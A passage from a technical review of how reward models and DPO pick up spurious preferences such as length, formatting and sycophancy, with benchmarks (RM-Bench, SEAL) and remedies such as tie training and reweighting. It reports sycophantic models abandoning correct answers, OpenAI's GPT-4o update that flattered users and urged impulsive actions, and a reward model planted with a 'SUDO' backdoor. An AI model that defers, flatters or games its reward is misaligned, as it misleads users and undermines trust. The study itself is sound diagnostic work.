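(2/3) × 25% + (1/3) × 50% = 33%

Annotators who dislike sustainability and choose it a third of the time, whether or not it is relevant, produce the same 33%. A regression on sustainability alone would estimate the same effect in both cases.

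The two explanations differ only for pairs in which both responses are equally relevant, where the response about sustainability should win 50% of the time under the first explanation and 33% under the second. Adding relevance to the regression would distinguish them, but only if the dataset contains enough such pairs and relevance is measured well. If it is measured poorly, sustainability will get some weight even if the first explanation is correct, just as length does when a model detects accuracy imperfectly.

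Analysts also have to know which features to include. Movva and colleagues control only for length when they estimate each effect. Sharma and colleagues include all 23 features at once and check their results by leaving out one feature at a time, which changes the effects somewhat but preserves the overall pattern. This suggests that omitting a feature similar to the 23 would not change the pattern much, but an important feature unlike them could still be missing.

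Controlling for a feature can also hide a real preference. If annotators like detailed answers, and detail makes answers longer, comparing answers of equal length removes part of the advantage of detail. Whether to control for length depends on whether length causes the choice, results from something that does, or merely occurs with it. The observed pairs don't contain that information.

Some annotators in Community Alignment explained in writing why they chose a response, which provides evidence from outside the regression. A language model matched 60% of 5,000 such explanations to at least one of the four features active in that pair, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features. But people can't always describe their own reasons, and a match doesn't show that the feature caused the choice. A stronger test would be to change one feature of a response, keep everything else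 the same and ask annotators to choose again.

Movva and colleagues point out that a reward model can learn any feature that predicts the labels, regardless of why people preferred one response to another. Their reasons matter when sustainability is relevant to a user's question.

### Sycophancy from neutral pairs

Preference data can teach a model sycophancy even when the preferred responses agree with users no more often than the rejected ones. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo-3-7B, an open language model whose developers released its training data. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?". The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after it.

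Nothing in the data seemed to explain the change. Only 4% of the pairs came from conversations with several turns, and only 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact. A language model labeled 5.9% of the preferred responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones as agreeing with a view the user had expressed. When exactly one response endorsed a false premise, that response was preferred only 10.6% of the time. An analysis like that of Sharma and colleagues would probably have indicated that these data discourage sycophancy.

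The cause seems to be who wrote the responses. In nearly half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B, a large model, wrote the preferred response, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The labels in these pairs therefore record which model wrote each response. The reward that best fits such labels is the same kind of log ratio that turned the word probabilities of Gemma and Llama into a reward:

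r(y) = log(p_C(y) / p_R(y))

Here p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that the large and the small model give to a response y. This reward favours any response the large model is more likely to write than the small one is. The large model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the small one, so the reward would favour giving in on prompts that contain a challenge. But the pairs contain almost no such prompts, and the algebra doesn't explain how training on ordinary answers carries over to them.

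Blank and colleagues tested the effect of the writers by swapping the labels in these pairs. The trained model gave in 35% of the time when the large model's responses were labeled as preferred, and 0.6% of the time when the small model's were. They also trained 15 models on responses from other pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

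This correlation has the same weakness as the regressions on features. Larger models were often more sycophantic, so the ratio may also reflect a difference in size or ability. The trained models could have learned to resemble a large model in general and become sycophantic as a result. The label swap shows that the contrast between writers matters, but it reverses all their differences at once, so it can't isolate the effect of sycophancy.

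The contrast between preferred and rejected responses mattered more than the preferred responses alone. Training a model to imitate only the preferred responses increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, while six other methods that use both increased it at least as much as DPO.

Blank and colleagues could not find a small group of pairs responsible for the sycophancy. They removed up to 60,000 pairs whose effect on the model's internal activity most resembled the change after DPO, but sycophancy hardly fell. In the LMArena votes, by contrast, relabelling 1,000 pairs changed the reward model a great deal. In the OLMo data, training on about 75,000 random pairs from the two Qwen models produced the full effect, so developers could discard most of the dataset without reducing sycophancy.

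Sycophancy rose less when the responses came from many models. The other large part of the OLMo data draws on 23 models, with GPT-4.1 choosing the winners, and training on that part alone produced less than half of the increase. Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a similar mixture, became slightly less sycophantic during DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced its training responses with ones from the two Qwen models, its sycophancy more than doubled. They tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and only this form of sycophancy, so the effect may differ in larger models or other kinds of conversation.

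## Tests of what trained reward models reward

Training on the OLMo pairs produced sycophancy, though the pairs themselves showed almost no sign of it, so developers need to test the finished reward model as well as the data. The usual test is accuracy on new pairs, but when a feature nearly always accompanies the right answer, accuracy reveals little about whether the model rewards the feature or correctness. RewardBench, the most widely used test of reward models, has this problem. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that scores on it are close to the maximum, and that in its maths questions the preferred answer often puts the result in a LaTeX box, while the rejected one puts it after "# Answer". A reward model that rewarded only the box would get those questions right. Better tests separate such features from correctness, either statistically or by changing the responses.

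### Regression on a reward model's scores

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, compared two small open reward models. One had trained on general tasks such as summarising, and the other had also trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the texts in all 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs for 19 features. Two were the intended ones, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were features a reward model might pick up by accident. The researchers then regressed the reward on the labels:

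r(t) = α_i + Σ β_τ t(τ) + error

Here t(τ) is 1 if text t has feature τ and 0 if it doesn't, and α_i covers whatever the two texts in pair i share, mainly the prompt. The coefficient β_τ is the feature's "imprint", the number of points it adds to the reward when the other labels are equal.

The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the first model and 2.09 in the second, whose rewards ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on HH-RLHF therefore taught the model to reward harmlessness, as intended, but more than half of the reward for eloquence remained.

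As with the regressions on human choices, eloquence may stand in for a kind of quality that the other 18 labels don't capture. Because of the α_i term, a pair affects a feature's coefficient only if its two texts have different labels for that feature. GPT-4 Turbo indicated no preference between the two texts on helpfulness and harmlessness in 73% of pairs, and other labelling models gave different labels for some features.

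The second reward model still scored the rejected text higher in 26% of pairs, although it had trained on this dataset. Revel and colleagues call this alignment resistance, but questionable labels from the annotators may explain part of it. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotators on 86% of the pairs where both reward models also agreed with them, but on only 34% of the pairs where both reward models disagreed with them. Either many of the labels in that second group are doubtful or the three models share a bias.

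Revel and colleagues ran a more direct test by having a small language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone. They measured how close the rewrites stayed to the originals in meaning, and analysed only those whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels had not changed. The reward model's agreement with annotators fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in sentiment had a significant effect. The odds of a new error rose by 13% when the preferred text became less positive and by 12% when the rejected text became more positive. Either change would raise an error rate of 10% to about 11%.

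Some features, such as resemblance to a particular language model's writing, are hard to edit into a response without changing anything else. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that each of ten language models assigned to a response, relative to the median of the others, and correlated this with the rewards for 4,800 responses. All five reward models tested showed significant correlations. Their average size was about 0.1, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with the style of at least one language model. Responses to which one language model assigns unusually high probability may also have better or worse content, so the correlations don't show that style itself changed the reward.

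### RM-Bench: the same answers in three styles

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on answers whose style and correctness vary separately. It has about 1,300 prompts on chat, maths, code and safety, each with a right and a wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote both, except for some harmful responses, so in most pairs a reward model can't score the right answer higher just because it came from a stronger writer. The errors can be subtle, as in one wrong answer that says Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum "entanglement" instead of "superposition". One reward model gave the right answer 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong one 4.66.

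GPT-4o wrote detailed answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists. It then removed the formatting to make a plain version, and summarised that to make a short one. Pairing each style of right answer with each style of wrong answer gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three "Easy" comparisons, the right answer has more detail, more formatting or both. In the three "Normal" ones the styles match, and in the three "Hard" ones the wrong answer has more detail, more formatting or both.

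In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on Skywork's public preference data, as the baseline for a reweighting experiment. The table shows its results, averaged over five training runs, alongside those of other models.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on Skywork data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
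| Skywork-Reward v0.2 (27B, Gemma 2) | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% | 67.6% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (0.6B, Qwen3) | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 74.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B, Qwen3) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 82.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B, Llama 3.1) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 92.8% |
| The same, with more training pairs | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 96.0% |

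A reward model that ignored style and couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would score about 50% on every split. The Gemma 2 9B model scores 70.6% when styles match, so it can tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but it scores below 50% on Hard. It must be choosing wrong answers there because of their length or formatting. The 66.9% average doesn't reveal this, since a model that ignored style and scored 66.9% on every split would have the same average.

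Log-odds roughly measure how much each feature affects the reward model's choices. An accuracy of 70.6% corresponds to log-odds of 0.88 in favour of the right answer. Richer style adds about 1.1 when the right answer has it and subtracts about 1.2 when the wrong answer has it. Style therefore affects this model's choices somewhat more than correctness does, even though longer responses win only slightly more often in typical preference data.

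The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model has almost the same profile, although it scores 94.3% on RewardBench. SOLAR, a chat model that Liu and colleagues tested using its implicit DPO reward, has the opposite bias. It does best when the right answer is plainer than the wrong one, so the test's design does not by itself produce low Hard scores.

Stronger reward models do much better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a family of models trained on 26 million curated pairs. Fein and colleagues reported in 2026 that its 8-billion-parameter Llama version was leading the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. That version still makes nearly three times as many errors on Hard as on Normal. The highest-scoring version, which was also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed, makes about twice as many errors on Hard as on Normal. A Qwen3 model of similar size, trained on the same 26 million pairs,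 reached only 70.1% on Hard, so the starting model matters here too.

RM-Bench scores may predict how a policy trained on the reward model will behave, but the evidence is limited. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models with the policies trained on them and found a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) between RM-Bench scores and the policies' results on maths, code and safety tasks. The correlation for RewardBench was 0.21 (p = 0.51). Four reward models are too few to establish that one benchmark predicts better than the other.

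### Whether an edit changes only style

The main objection to RM-Bench is that GPT-4o's edits may change quality as well as style. The short chat answers average 40 tokens and the formatted ones more than 400, so the short versions leave a lot out. Someone could reasonably prefer a detailed answer with one error to a correct single sentence. Summarising a wrong answer could also remove its error, and the human checks that Liu and colleagues describe for chat apply to the original answers.

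This objection is weaker for maths and code, where a wrong answer gives the wrong result or fails the program's tests, however much detail it adds. Yet the model with the highest average in 2024 scored 28.4% on Hard maths and 30.7% on Hard code, well below its overall Hard score of 46.6%. It probably had trouble recognising correct solutions in these subjects, so style had more influence on its scores.

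*RATE* (2024) corrects for side effects of editing by rewriting each text twice. Suppose a long response with some typos scores 4.0. A language model shortens it and fixes the typos, and the short version scores 4.1. That difference of 0.1 combines the effects of shortening the response and fixing the typos. The language model then lengthens the short version again, and the result scores 4.9. Both rewrites are free of typos, so comparing them gives length an effect of 0.8. This works only if the rewriter has the same side effects in both directions. It also can't separate the effect of length from that of information that only a longer response has room for.

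Fein and colleagues designed a test that doesn't need a neutral edit. They had a language model pad correct solutions to school maths problems from an average of 171 words to 477, and compared both the original and padded versions with an incorrect solution of ordinary length. A reward model may reasonably penalize padding, but a padded correct solution should still beat an incorrect one as often as the original did.

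All five reward models failed this test, but in different directions. An older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, did no better than chance on solutions of ordinary length but usually chose the correct solution when it was padded. Several newer models were less likely to choose the correct solution when it was padded. Fein and colleagues suggest that the developers overcorrected for a preference for length. The Llama version of *Skywork-Reward-V2* is one of these newer models, yet its rewards on RewardBench 2 have a positive correlation of 0.27 with length. A developer who looked only at that correlation might conclude that the model needs a stronger length penalty, which could make it even less likely to choose correct solutions that are padded.

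The same study added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. Hedging makes a correct answer a little less useful, but it should not make it worse than an incorrect one. Yet the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the confident one. Fein and colleagues also moved the correct option in multiple-choice questions between positions A and D, which doesn't change its quality. Every reward model still favoured some positions, with deviations of 2% to 28%.

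One test for sycophancy adds a user's suggested answer to the prompt. It uses only questions that the reward model answered correctly without a suggestion, so a changed answer can't be explained as deference on a question the model couldn't answer.

| Reward model | Sided with the user's wrong answer | Sided with the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
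| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

In the right-hand column, the AllenAI model almost never dropped a correct answer that the user also suggested, so its 58.3% in the left-hand column is clear evidence of deference. The DeBERTa model sided with the user about equally often in both cases, although it had answered all these questions correctly before. Much of its 63.3% may therefore come from unstable scores rather than a preference for agreement.

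Another way to avoid editing responses is to change the prompt. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, paired similar prompts that need different answers, such as what RAM stands for and what ROM stands for. "Random access memory" is right for one prompt and wrong for the other, but its length and tone are the same for both, so a reward model that ignored the prompt would score 50%. Reward models based on LLaMA-7B averaged 53.6% over four datasets. A majority vote of three of the researchers scored about 83% on 100 examples.

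Shen and colleagues also tested whether the reward models scored a response higher with its own prompt than with the similar one. The models did so 49.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of a fault, because Bradley–Terry training never compares scores across prompts. The reward models are also several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

### Automatic searches for misjudged responses

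All the edits so far require someone to choose a feature to test. A search can look for errors without that choice, but it is then harder to tell which feature caused them.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) starts from pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. It finds the five positions in each response where a change would affect the reward most, has GPT-4o reword the text there, and repeats this until the preference flips, up to 15 times. On harmlessness pairs, this reversed 41% of the correct preferences of the Llama-based *Skywork-Reward-V2* model with 8 billion parameters, and 38% for a Qwen3-based one with 4 billion. The search used the reward model's own gradients, so ordinary paraphrases would probably cause far fewer reversals.

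The search relies on GPT-4o to follow its instruction to preserve meaning, but preserving meaning doesn't guarantee that quality stays the same. In one example, a reply that began "Sounds like alcohol is something you use to calm down" became "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to for unwinding". The advice is the same, but the tone is more flippant, which an annotator might mark down.

The researchers also added a warning to the preferred response that it might be harmful or misleading, and a sentence to the rejected response calling it helpful and safe. This reversed 36% of the Llama-based model's correct preferences, counting a preference as reversed if any of five such additions reversed it. A reward model should not rely on a response's description of its own quality, but a false warning does make a good answer worse, so some of these reversals may be reasonable.

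To find out what changes inside the reward model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. For the Llama-based model, a small classifier using these features could tell reworded pairs from original ones 94.6% of the time, compared with 50.9% using the model's raw activity. Accuracy fell to 72.5% when Claude did the rewording instead of GPT-4o, so the classifier had partly learned patterns specific to GPT-4o's rewording.

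Suppressing features gives better evidence of what causes the reversals. The researchers tried this on a reward model that others had trained to reverse its preferences when the word "SUDO" appears in the prompt. Suppressing the 200 features that the altered texts activated most relative to the originals restored 95% of the preferences that "SUDO" had reversed, while suppressing 200 random features restored 14%. For preferences reversed by paraphrasing, both restored 35%. The method can therefore find the features behind a planted trigger, but it didn't find those behind the errors on paraphrases.

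*Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, a method that searches for a reward model's scoring errors by writing new responses. REFORM starts with a policy trained to write the preferred kind of response. At each step, it picks one of the policy's most likely next words that gives the text so far a low reward, while keeping the text fluent. The result should be a good response that the reward model scores too low. REFORM also produces bad responses that score too high, by using a policy trained on reversed preferences and searching for high rewards.

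Gemini judged whether the responses were actually good or bad, so the evidence for each error is only as reliable as Gemini's judgement. REFORM found underrated good responses more effectively than random changes or a language model prompted with a list of relevant attributes. It did about as well as these simpler methods at finding overrated bad responses. Pathmanathan and Huang note that REFORM finds errors but doesn't identify the reasons for them.

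They then generated such responses for 5% of the training pairs, added the ones the reward model had misjudged to the training data with correct labels, and retrained the model. On two safety datasets, the retrained models lost less accuracy on average than the originals when the researchers padded responses or repeated or misspelt harmful words, but did slightly worse when they capitalised those words. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the drops amount to three and nine pairs, too few to show that retraining reduces accuracy.

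### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Tests before release can also miss a problem. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

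OpenAI wrote in its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI wrote in a later account, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". According to a DeepLearning.AI summary, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company's offline evaluations did not catch the problem. Some testers had found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because A/B tests, in which some users try the new version, had positive results.

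Changing only the weights on reward signals can reverse a policy's behaviour. Suppose a flattering reply loses 1 point on the primary signal and gains 2 on user ratings. If ratings have 20% of the weight, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.4 points. At 40%, it raises the total by 0.2.

OpenAI's account shows that the company added the rating signal, that the updated model was more sycophantic and that the evaluations missed it, but it doesn't show that the rating signal caused the sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's "early assessment" that each change "may have played a part" in combination with the others. Isolating the effect of the ratings would require training the same update without them, and the account includes no such comparison.

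The account also does not show whether users gave a thumbs-up to flattery itself or to something that tended to come with it, such as warmth or encouragement. Sharma and colleagues found that annotators tend to choose responses that agree with the user, which makes the first explanation plausible, but those annotators were judging individual responses for Anthropic, not rating their own conversations in ChatGPT. If users did like the flattery, the A/B tests were a poor check on the new signal, because both measured users' immediate approval.

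## Experiments that add, choose or reweight examples

When a test shows that a reward model rewards length, developers can change the examples it learns from. New examples help if they change how length and accuracy occur together. The two-feature case from the theory of correlated features shows how much each kind of example helps. There, accuracy and length have a correlation of 0.5, and winners lead by 1 in accuracy and 0.8 in length, counted in tenths. Training then gives accuracy a weight of 0.8 and length 0.4.

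### More pairs, opposed pairs and ties

More pairs of the same kind reduce random error but don't change these weights, because the weights depend only on averages that stay the same.

In an opposed pair, the spurious feature points to the wrong response, for example because the better response is shorter. Suppose a quarter of the pairs have the same differences in accuracy as the rest but the opposite differences in length. The winners' average lead in length then falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Training on this mixture gives accuracy a weight of 0.96 and length a weight of 0.16.

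Tie training, the remedy that Moya and colleagues propose, uses ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features. A coin flip decides which response in each tie counts as the winner, and the ties enter the ordinary DPO or reward-model loss. The coin flip makes the average length difference among the ties zero, so they add nothing to the mean difference μ, but they add to the second-moment matrix Σ because squared differences don't cancel. Only the entry for length grows, because the two responses in each tie are equally accurate.

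If strict pairs, the ones with a real winner, make up a fraction α of the data, the equilibrium equation Σw = (2/β)μ becomes

(αΣ + (1 − α)Σ_tie) w = (2/β) αμ

Dividing by α gives

(Σ + ((1 − α)/α) Σ_tie) w = (2/β) μ

This resembles the penalty on the squared size of the weights, which moved weight from accuracy to length, but here the penalty applies only to the spurious weights. Ties increase the curvature of the loss along the spurious directions but not along the intended ones.

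With 25% ties, (1 − α)/α is one third. If lengths differ as much within ties as within strict pairs, the two equations, again without the constant 2/β, are

w_c + 0.5 w_s = 1

0.5 w_c + 1.33 w_s = 0.8

The solution is 0.86 for accuracy and 0.28 for length. The next table compares ties with mirrored pairs.

| Share of the data | Weights with ties (accuracy, length) | Weights with opposed pairs (accuracy, length) |
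|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.80, 0.40 |
| 25% | 0.86, 0.28 | 0.96, 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.91, 0.17 | 1.00, 0.00 |
| 75% | 0.96, 0.08 | 0.96, −0.16 |

Opposed pairs work faster, but too many of them make the reward penalise length. Ties can't cause this. If a model scores one tied response 2 higher than the other instead of scoring them equally, its loss on the pair falls by 0.57 when the coin flip that labels the pair agrees and rises by 1.43 when it doesn't. The average loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, and once they are, ties no longer shift them on average.

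Theorem 6.2 extends the result to many features. Under a regularity condition, adding ties never increases the combined contribution of the spurious features to the model's margins, and it reduces that contribution if the ties vary along directions the model relies on. When the spurious features are uncorrelated with each other and equally variable, the spurious weights shrink at least to a fraction

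αλ₀ / (αλ₀ + (1 − α)σ²)

of their former size, where λ₀ and σ² are the mean squared spurious differences in strict pairs and in ties. For 25% ties and equal variation, this fraction is 0.75, which would bring a length weight of 0.4 down to 0.30 or less.

The guarantee covers the combined contribution, so an individual weight can still grow. Suppose responses also differ in formatting, which has a correlation of 0.8 with length and the same average lead and correlation with accuracy as length. Without ties, length and formatting each get a weight of 0.23. Adding many ties that vary only in length would bring the length weight close to zero but raise the formatting weight to 0.40, because formatting can predict most of what length used to predict. The combined contribution would fall by only about a sixth. The ties have to vary in formatting too to prevent this shift.

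Training on ties can also make a model slightly worse at ranking ordinary pairs. If the model recognises accuracy imperfectly, length helps it rank those pairs, and training on ties teaches it to stop using length. However, the model does better on pairs where the longer response is not the more accurate one.

### Tests on hotels and a small network

Moya and colleagues tried tie training on their hotel recommendations, using pairs of hotels with nearly equal true value but very different irrelevant attributes. Accuracy on pairs like those in training stayed at 92%. When they reversed the correlation between value and the irrelevant attributes, accuracy was 87%, compared with 64% for ordinary DPO. The extra training data doesn't explain the full gain, because adding the same number of ties with little contrast in the irrelevant attributes raised accuracy to only 77%.

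In the remaining test, where the irrelevant attributes were unrelated to value, accuracy rose only from 74% to 83%, below the 87% in the reversed test. A model that ignored those attributes should do equally well in all three tests, and one that still rewarded them should do worst in the reversed test. This model did neither, so we can't conclude that ties removed its reliance on the attributes.

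In the experiment with a small neural network and a strong shortcut, making 25% of the data ties raised accuracy from about 25% to about 70% when the correlation was reversed. The improvement appeared only with large training sets. With few pairs, random error in what the network learns matters more than the shortcut. Even with ties, the network was about 45 percentage points more accurate on pairs where the spurious features agreed with quality than on pairs where they didn't, down from about 70 points without ties.

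### Judging that two responses are equally good

Tie training seems to require the judgement that the reward model is supposed to learn. Someone who can tell that two responses of different length and tone are equally good could presumably have compared responses correctly to begin with.

The method's developers accept that it doesn't help anyone find ties, but reply that it addresses a different problem, in which the labels are right and the model still learns to rely on something that correlates with quality. Moya and colleagues add that the two responses need only be nearly equal in quality, and their hotel and network experiments both used near-ties. Annotation interfaces with a tie option may already collect some of these pairs.

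Biased judges remain a problem, and the two-feature case shows what they would teach. Suppose annotators care about length 0.4 times as much as accuracy. They will call two responses equal when one is longer by 1 and less accurate by 0.4, a difference of (−0.4, 1). Random labels on such pairs push the model to score them equally, which requires

−0.4 w_c + w_s = 0

so the length weight moves towards 0.4 times the accuracy weight. The ties have taught the model the annotators' own taste for length.

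Training on ties, which are pairs of responses judged equally good, can still improve the reward. Most preference labels come from quick judgements, but developers need far fewer ties than labels, so they can ask careful experts to find them. The reward will then move towards the experts' standard, which may give much less weight to length, but it can't get better than that standard. If even the experts can't see a flaw, they will judge a flawed response and a sound one equal, and training on that tie will teach the model to ignore the flaw.

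### Making ties and contrasts by editing

Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of existing examples with one property changed. Developers who know which spurious feature they want the reward model to ignore can make a tie by changing that feature, for instance by having a program delete the emojis from a response. They can also change an intended feature, for example by inserting a factual error while keeping the length and tone the same. This produces a strict pair in which only that feature can explain the preference.

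Language models can make such edits in bulk, but they may change more than they should, as with the rewritten answers in RM-Bench. If a shorter version leaves out useful information, labelling the two versions a tie teaches the reward model that the information has no value.

Other methods try to avoid naming the spurious feature. According to *Selective Tie Learning* by Moya and colleagues, RRM (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) takes two answers to other prompts and treats them as equally good replies to the current one. If the prompt asks for a bread recipe, an essay on tax law and a football report are equally useless, however long or well formatted they are. Two random responses differ in many ways at once, so the ties could weaken the reward model's reliance on several spurious features without anyone listing them.

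The theory of tie training doesn't cover these pairs, though, because the two responses usually differ in intended features as well. For example, the tax essay may be accurate and the football report full of mistakes. Labelling them a tie trains the model to ignore accuracy when a response is off topic, and a model that generalizes this too widely would also give accuracy less weight on relevant answers.

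*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that also generates counterfactual examples. As Wang and colleagues note, Crome is meant to work without a list of spurious features, but its developers didn't test it on RM-Bench. We therefore can't compare its effect on style with that of the methods below.

OffsetBias, a 2024 dataset, supplies opposed pairs. One prompt asks for a way to reduce water pollution. The preferred answer is a single sentence about hazardous waste, and the rejected answer is a long, formatted list of ways to reduce air pollution. A reward model that prefers long lists to relevant answers will rank this pair incorrectly, and training on the pair will push the model away from that preference.

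### Choosing which ties to train on

Some ties teach a model much more than others. If the model already scores two tied responses equally, training on them changes almost nothing. *Selective Tie Learning* works out how much each tie would help. Let d be the spurious difference between the two responses and m the model's margin between them. Averaged over both possible labels, the tie pushes the weights in proportion to

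(β/2) · tanh(m/2) · d

The tanh factor is 0.10 at a margin of 0.2, 0.76 at a margin of 2 and 0.96 at a margin of 4. A tie therefore has the strongest effect on the model when the model strongly prefers one of two equally good responses, a preference that can only come from spurious features.

Depending on the direction of its push, a tie can reduce or increase the model's reliance on spurious features. Ties push on the spurious weights while the strict pairs pull all the weights back towards a good fit, so correcting one spurious feature can strengthen another, as in the example with formatting. The exact measure of a tie's influence accounts for this, and for some ties it predicts an increase in reliance on spurious features. When the researchers added one tie at a time and retrained the model in a linear simulation, the measure correctly predicted whether this reliance would rise or fall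 for 99.8% of the ties.

Calculating this influence for a language model takes a lot of compute, so Moya and colleagues also tried ranking ties by the size of the margin alone, which only requires the model to score the two responses. They prove that this is the best ranking based on margins alone if the spurious differences follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of correlations as in the preference data.

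In the main experiments, they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 5,000 strict pairs, scored a pool of 2,000 ties with that model, and retrained from scratch with the highest-ranked ties added. The new version of the hotel task had slightly different rules, and ordinary DPO did much worse on it than on the earlier version. In the emoji task's training data, safe responses usually had more emojis. The table gives accuracy with this correlation reversed and, in a "neutral" test, with no correlation.

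| Training data | Hotels, reversed | Hotels, neutral | Emojis, reversed | Emojis, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With 500 random ties | 74.6% | 85.7% | 59.3% | 77.5% |
| With the 500 ties with the largest margins | 92.1% | 92.9% | 68.4% | 81.3% |
| With all 2,000 ties | 95.3% | 95.8% | 75.5% | 84.0% |

The neutral test helps check whether the model has merely reversed the shortcut. A model that had learned to penalize large lobbies would do well in the reversed test, where better hotels have smaller ones, but the penalty would only add noise in the neutral test. Accuracy rose in both tests, so the ties didn't simply reverse the shortcut.

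With all 2,000 ties, the hotel model also scored 97.9% on pairs like those in training. Its three scores are within three points of each other, as we would expect if it nearly ignores the irrelevant attributes. The emoji model scored only 75.5% in the reversed test, so emojis still influenced its choices. Its score on ordinary pairs was 92.6%, down from 96.1% without ties. Recognising an unsafe response is probably harder for a small model than comparing prices, and emojis remain a useful clue when the model is unsure.

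Selection also helped a larger model, Qwen3-4B, although the researchers ran that test only once. Accuracy on reversed hotels was 62.6% with the 500 ties that had the largest margins and 27.2% with 500 random ties. On emojis, it was 71.1% and 63.4%.

Retraining from scratch reduced the average squared gap between the model's scores for equally good hotels from 27.4 to 0.5. When the researchers instead continued training the original Llama model on 2,000 ties, the gap rose to 32.8, even though accuracy on neutral hotels improved from 73.4% to 86.9%. Continued training may have made all the model's score differences larger. Its preference for irrelevant attributes could then grow in absolute terms while having less effect on its choices.

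### Reweighting the pairs already collected

Developers can also keep their existing pairs and change how much each one counts. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues do this by estimating how each pair affects a reward model's style bias. They call the procedure patterning.

It starts from a finished reward model. The researchers generate several hundred slightly altered copies by continuing training with random noise, while holding the copies close to the original. For each copy, they record its loss on every training pair and on the Easy, Normal and Hard parts of RM-Bench. Richer style favours the right answer in Easy comparisons and the wrong answer in Hard ones. The susceptibility of a loss φ, such as the Hard loss, to a training pair z is

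χ_z(φ) = −Cov(φ, ℓ_z − L)

where ℓ_z is the loss on that pair and L is the average training loss. If the copies that fit a pair unusually well also tend to do well on Hard comparisons, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility negative. Giving that pair more weight should then lower the Hard loss.

The next step runs this calculation backwards. The researchers choose a direction in which they want the losses to move, here (2, −1, −2), meaning a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Normal and Hard. Each pair then gets the weight

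ρ_z = 1 + α (χ⁺ dμ)_z

where dμ is the chosen direction, α sets the strength of the change (it is unrelated to the share of strict pairs above), and χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the table of susceptibilities. The pseudo-inverse finds the smallest change in the weights that would move the losses in that direction if the response were linear. About 5% of the 74,508 pairs got a negative weight, and for these the researchers swapped the winner and the loser. Finally, they trained a new reward model on the reweighted data.

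Averaged over five training runs, accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 14.2 points on Hard comparisons and fell by 14.0 on Easy ones. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points. Because RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main test, the gain on Hard comparisons shows that the researchers could change the losses they targeted, but it is weaker evidence about style bias elsewhere. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the target and strength.

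Weighting pairs only by the difference in length between the preferred and rejected answers was simpler but gave worse results. In a single run, accuracy was 72% on Hard comparisons and 46% on Easy ones. The reward model now preferred plainer answers, and its accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 9.4 points.

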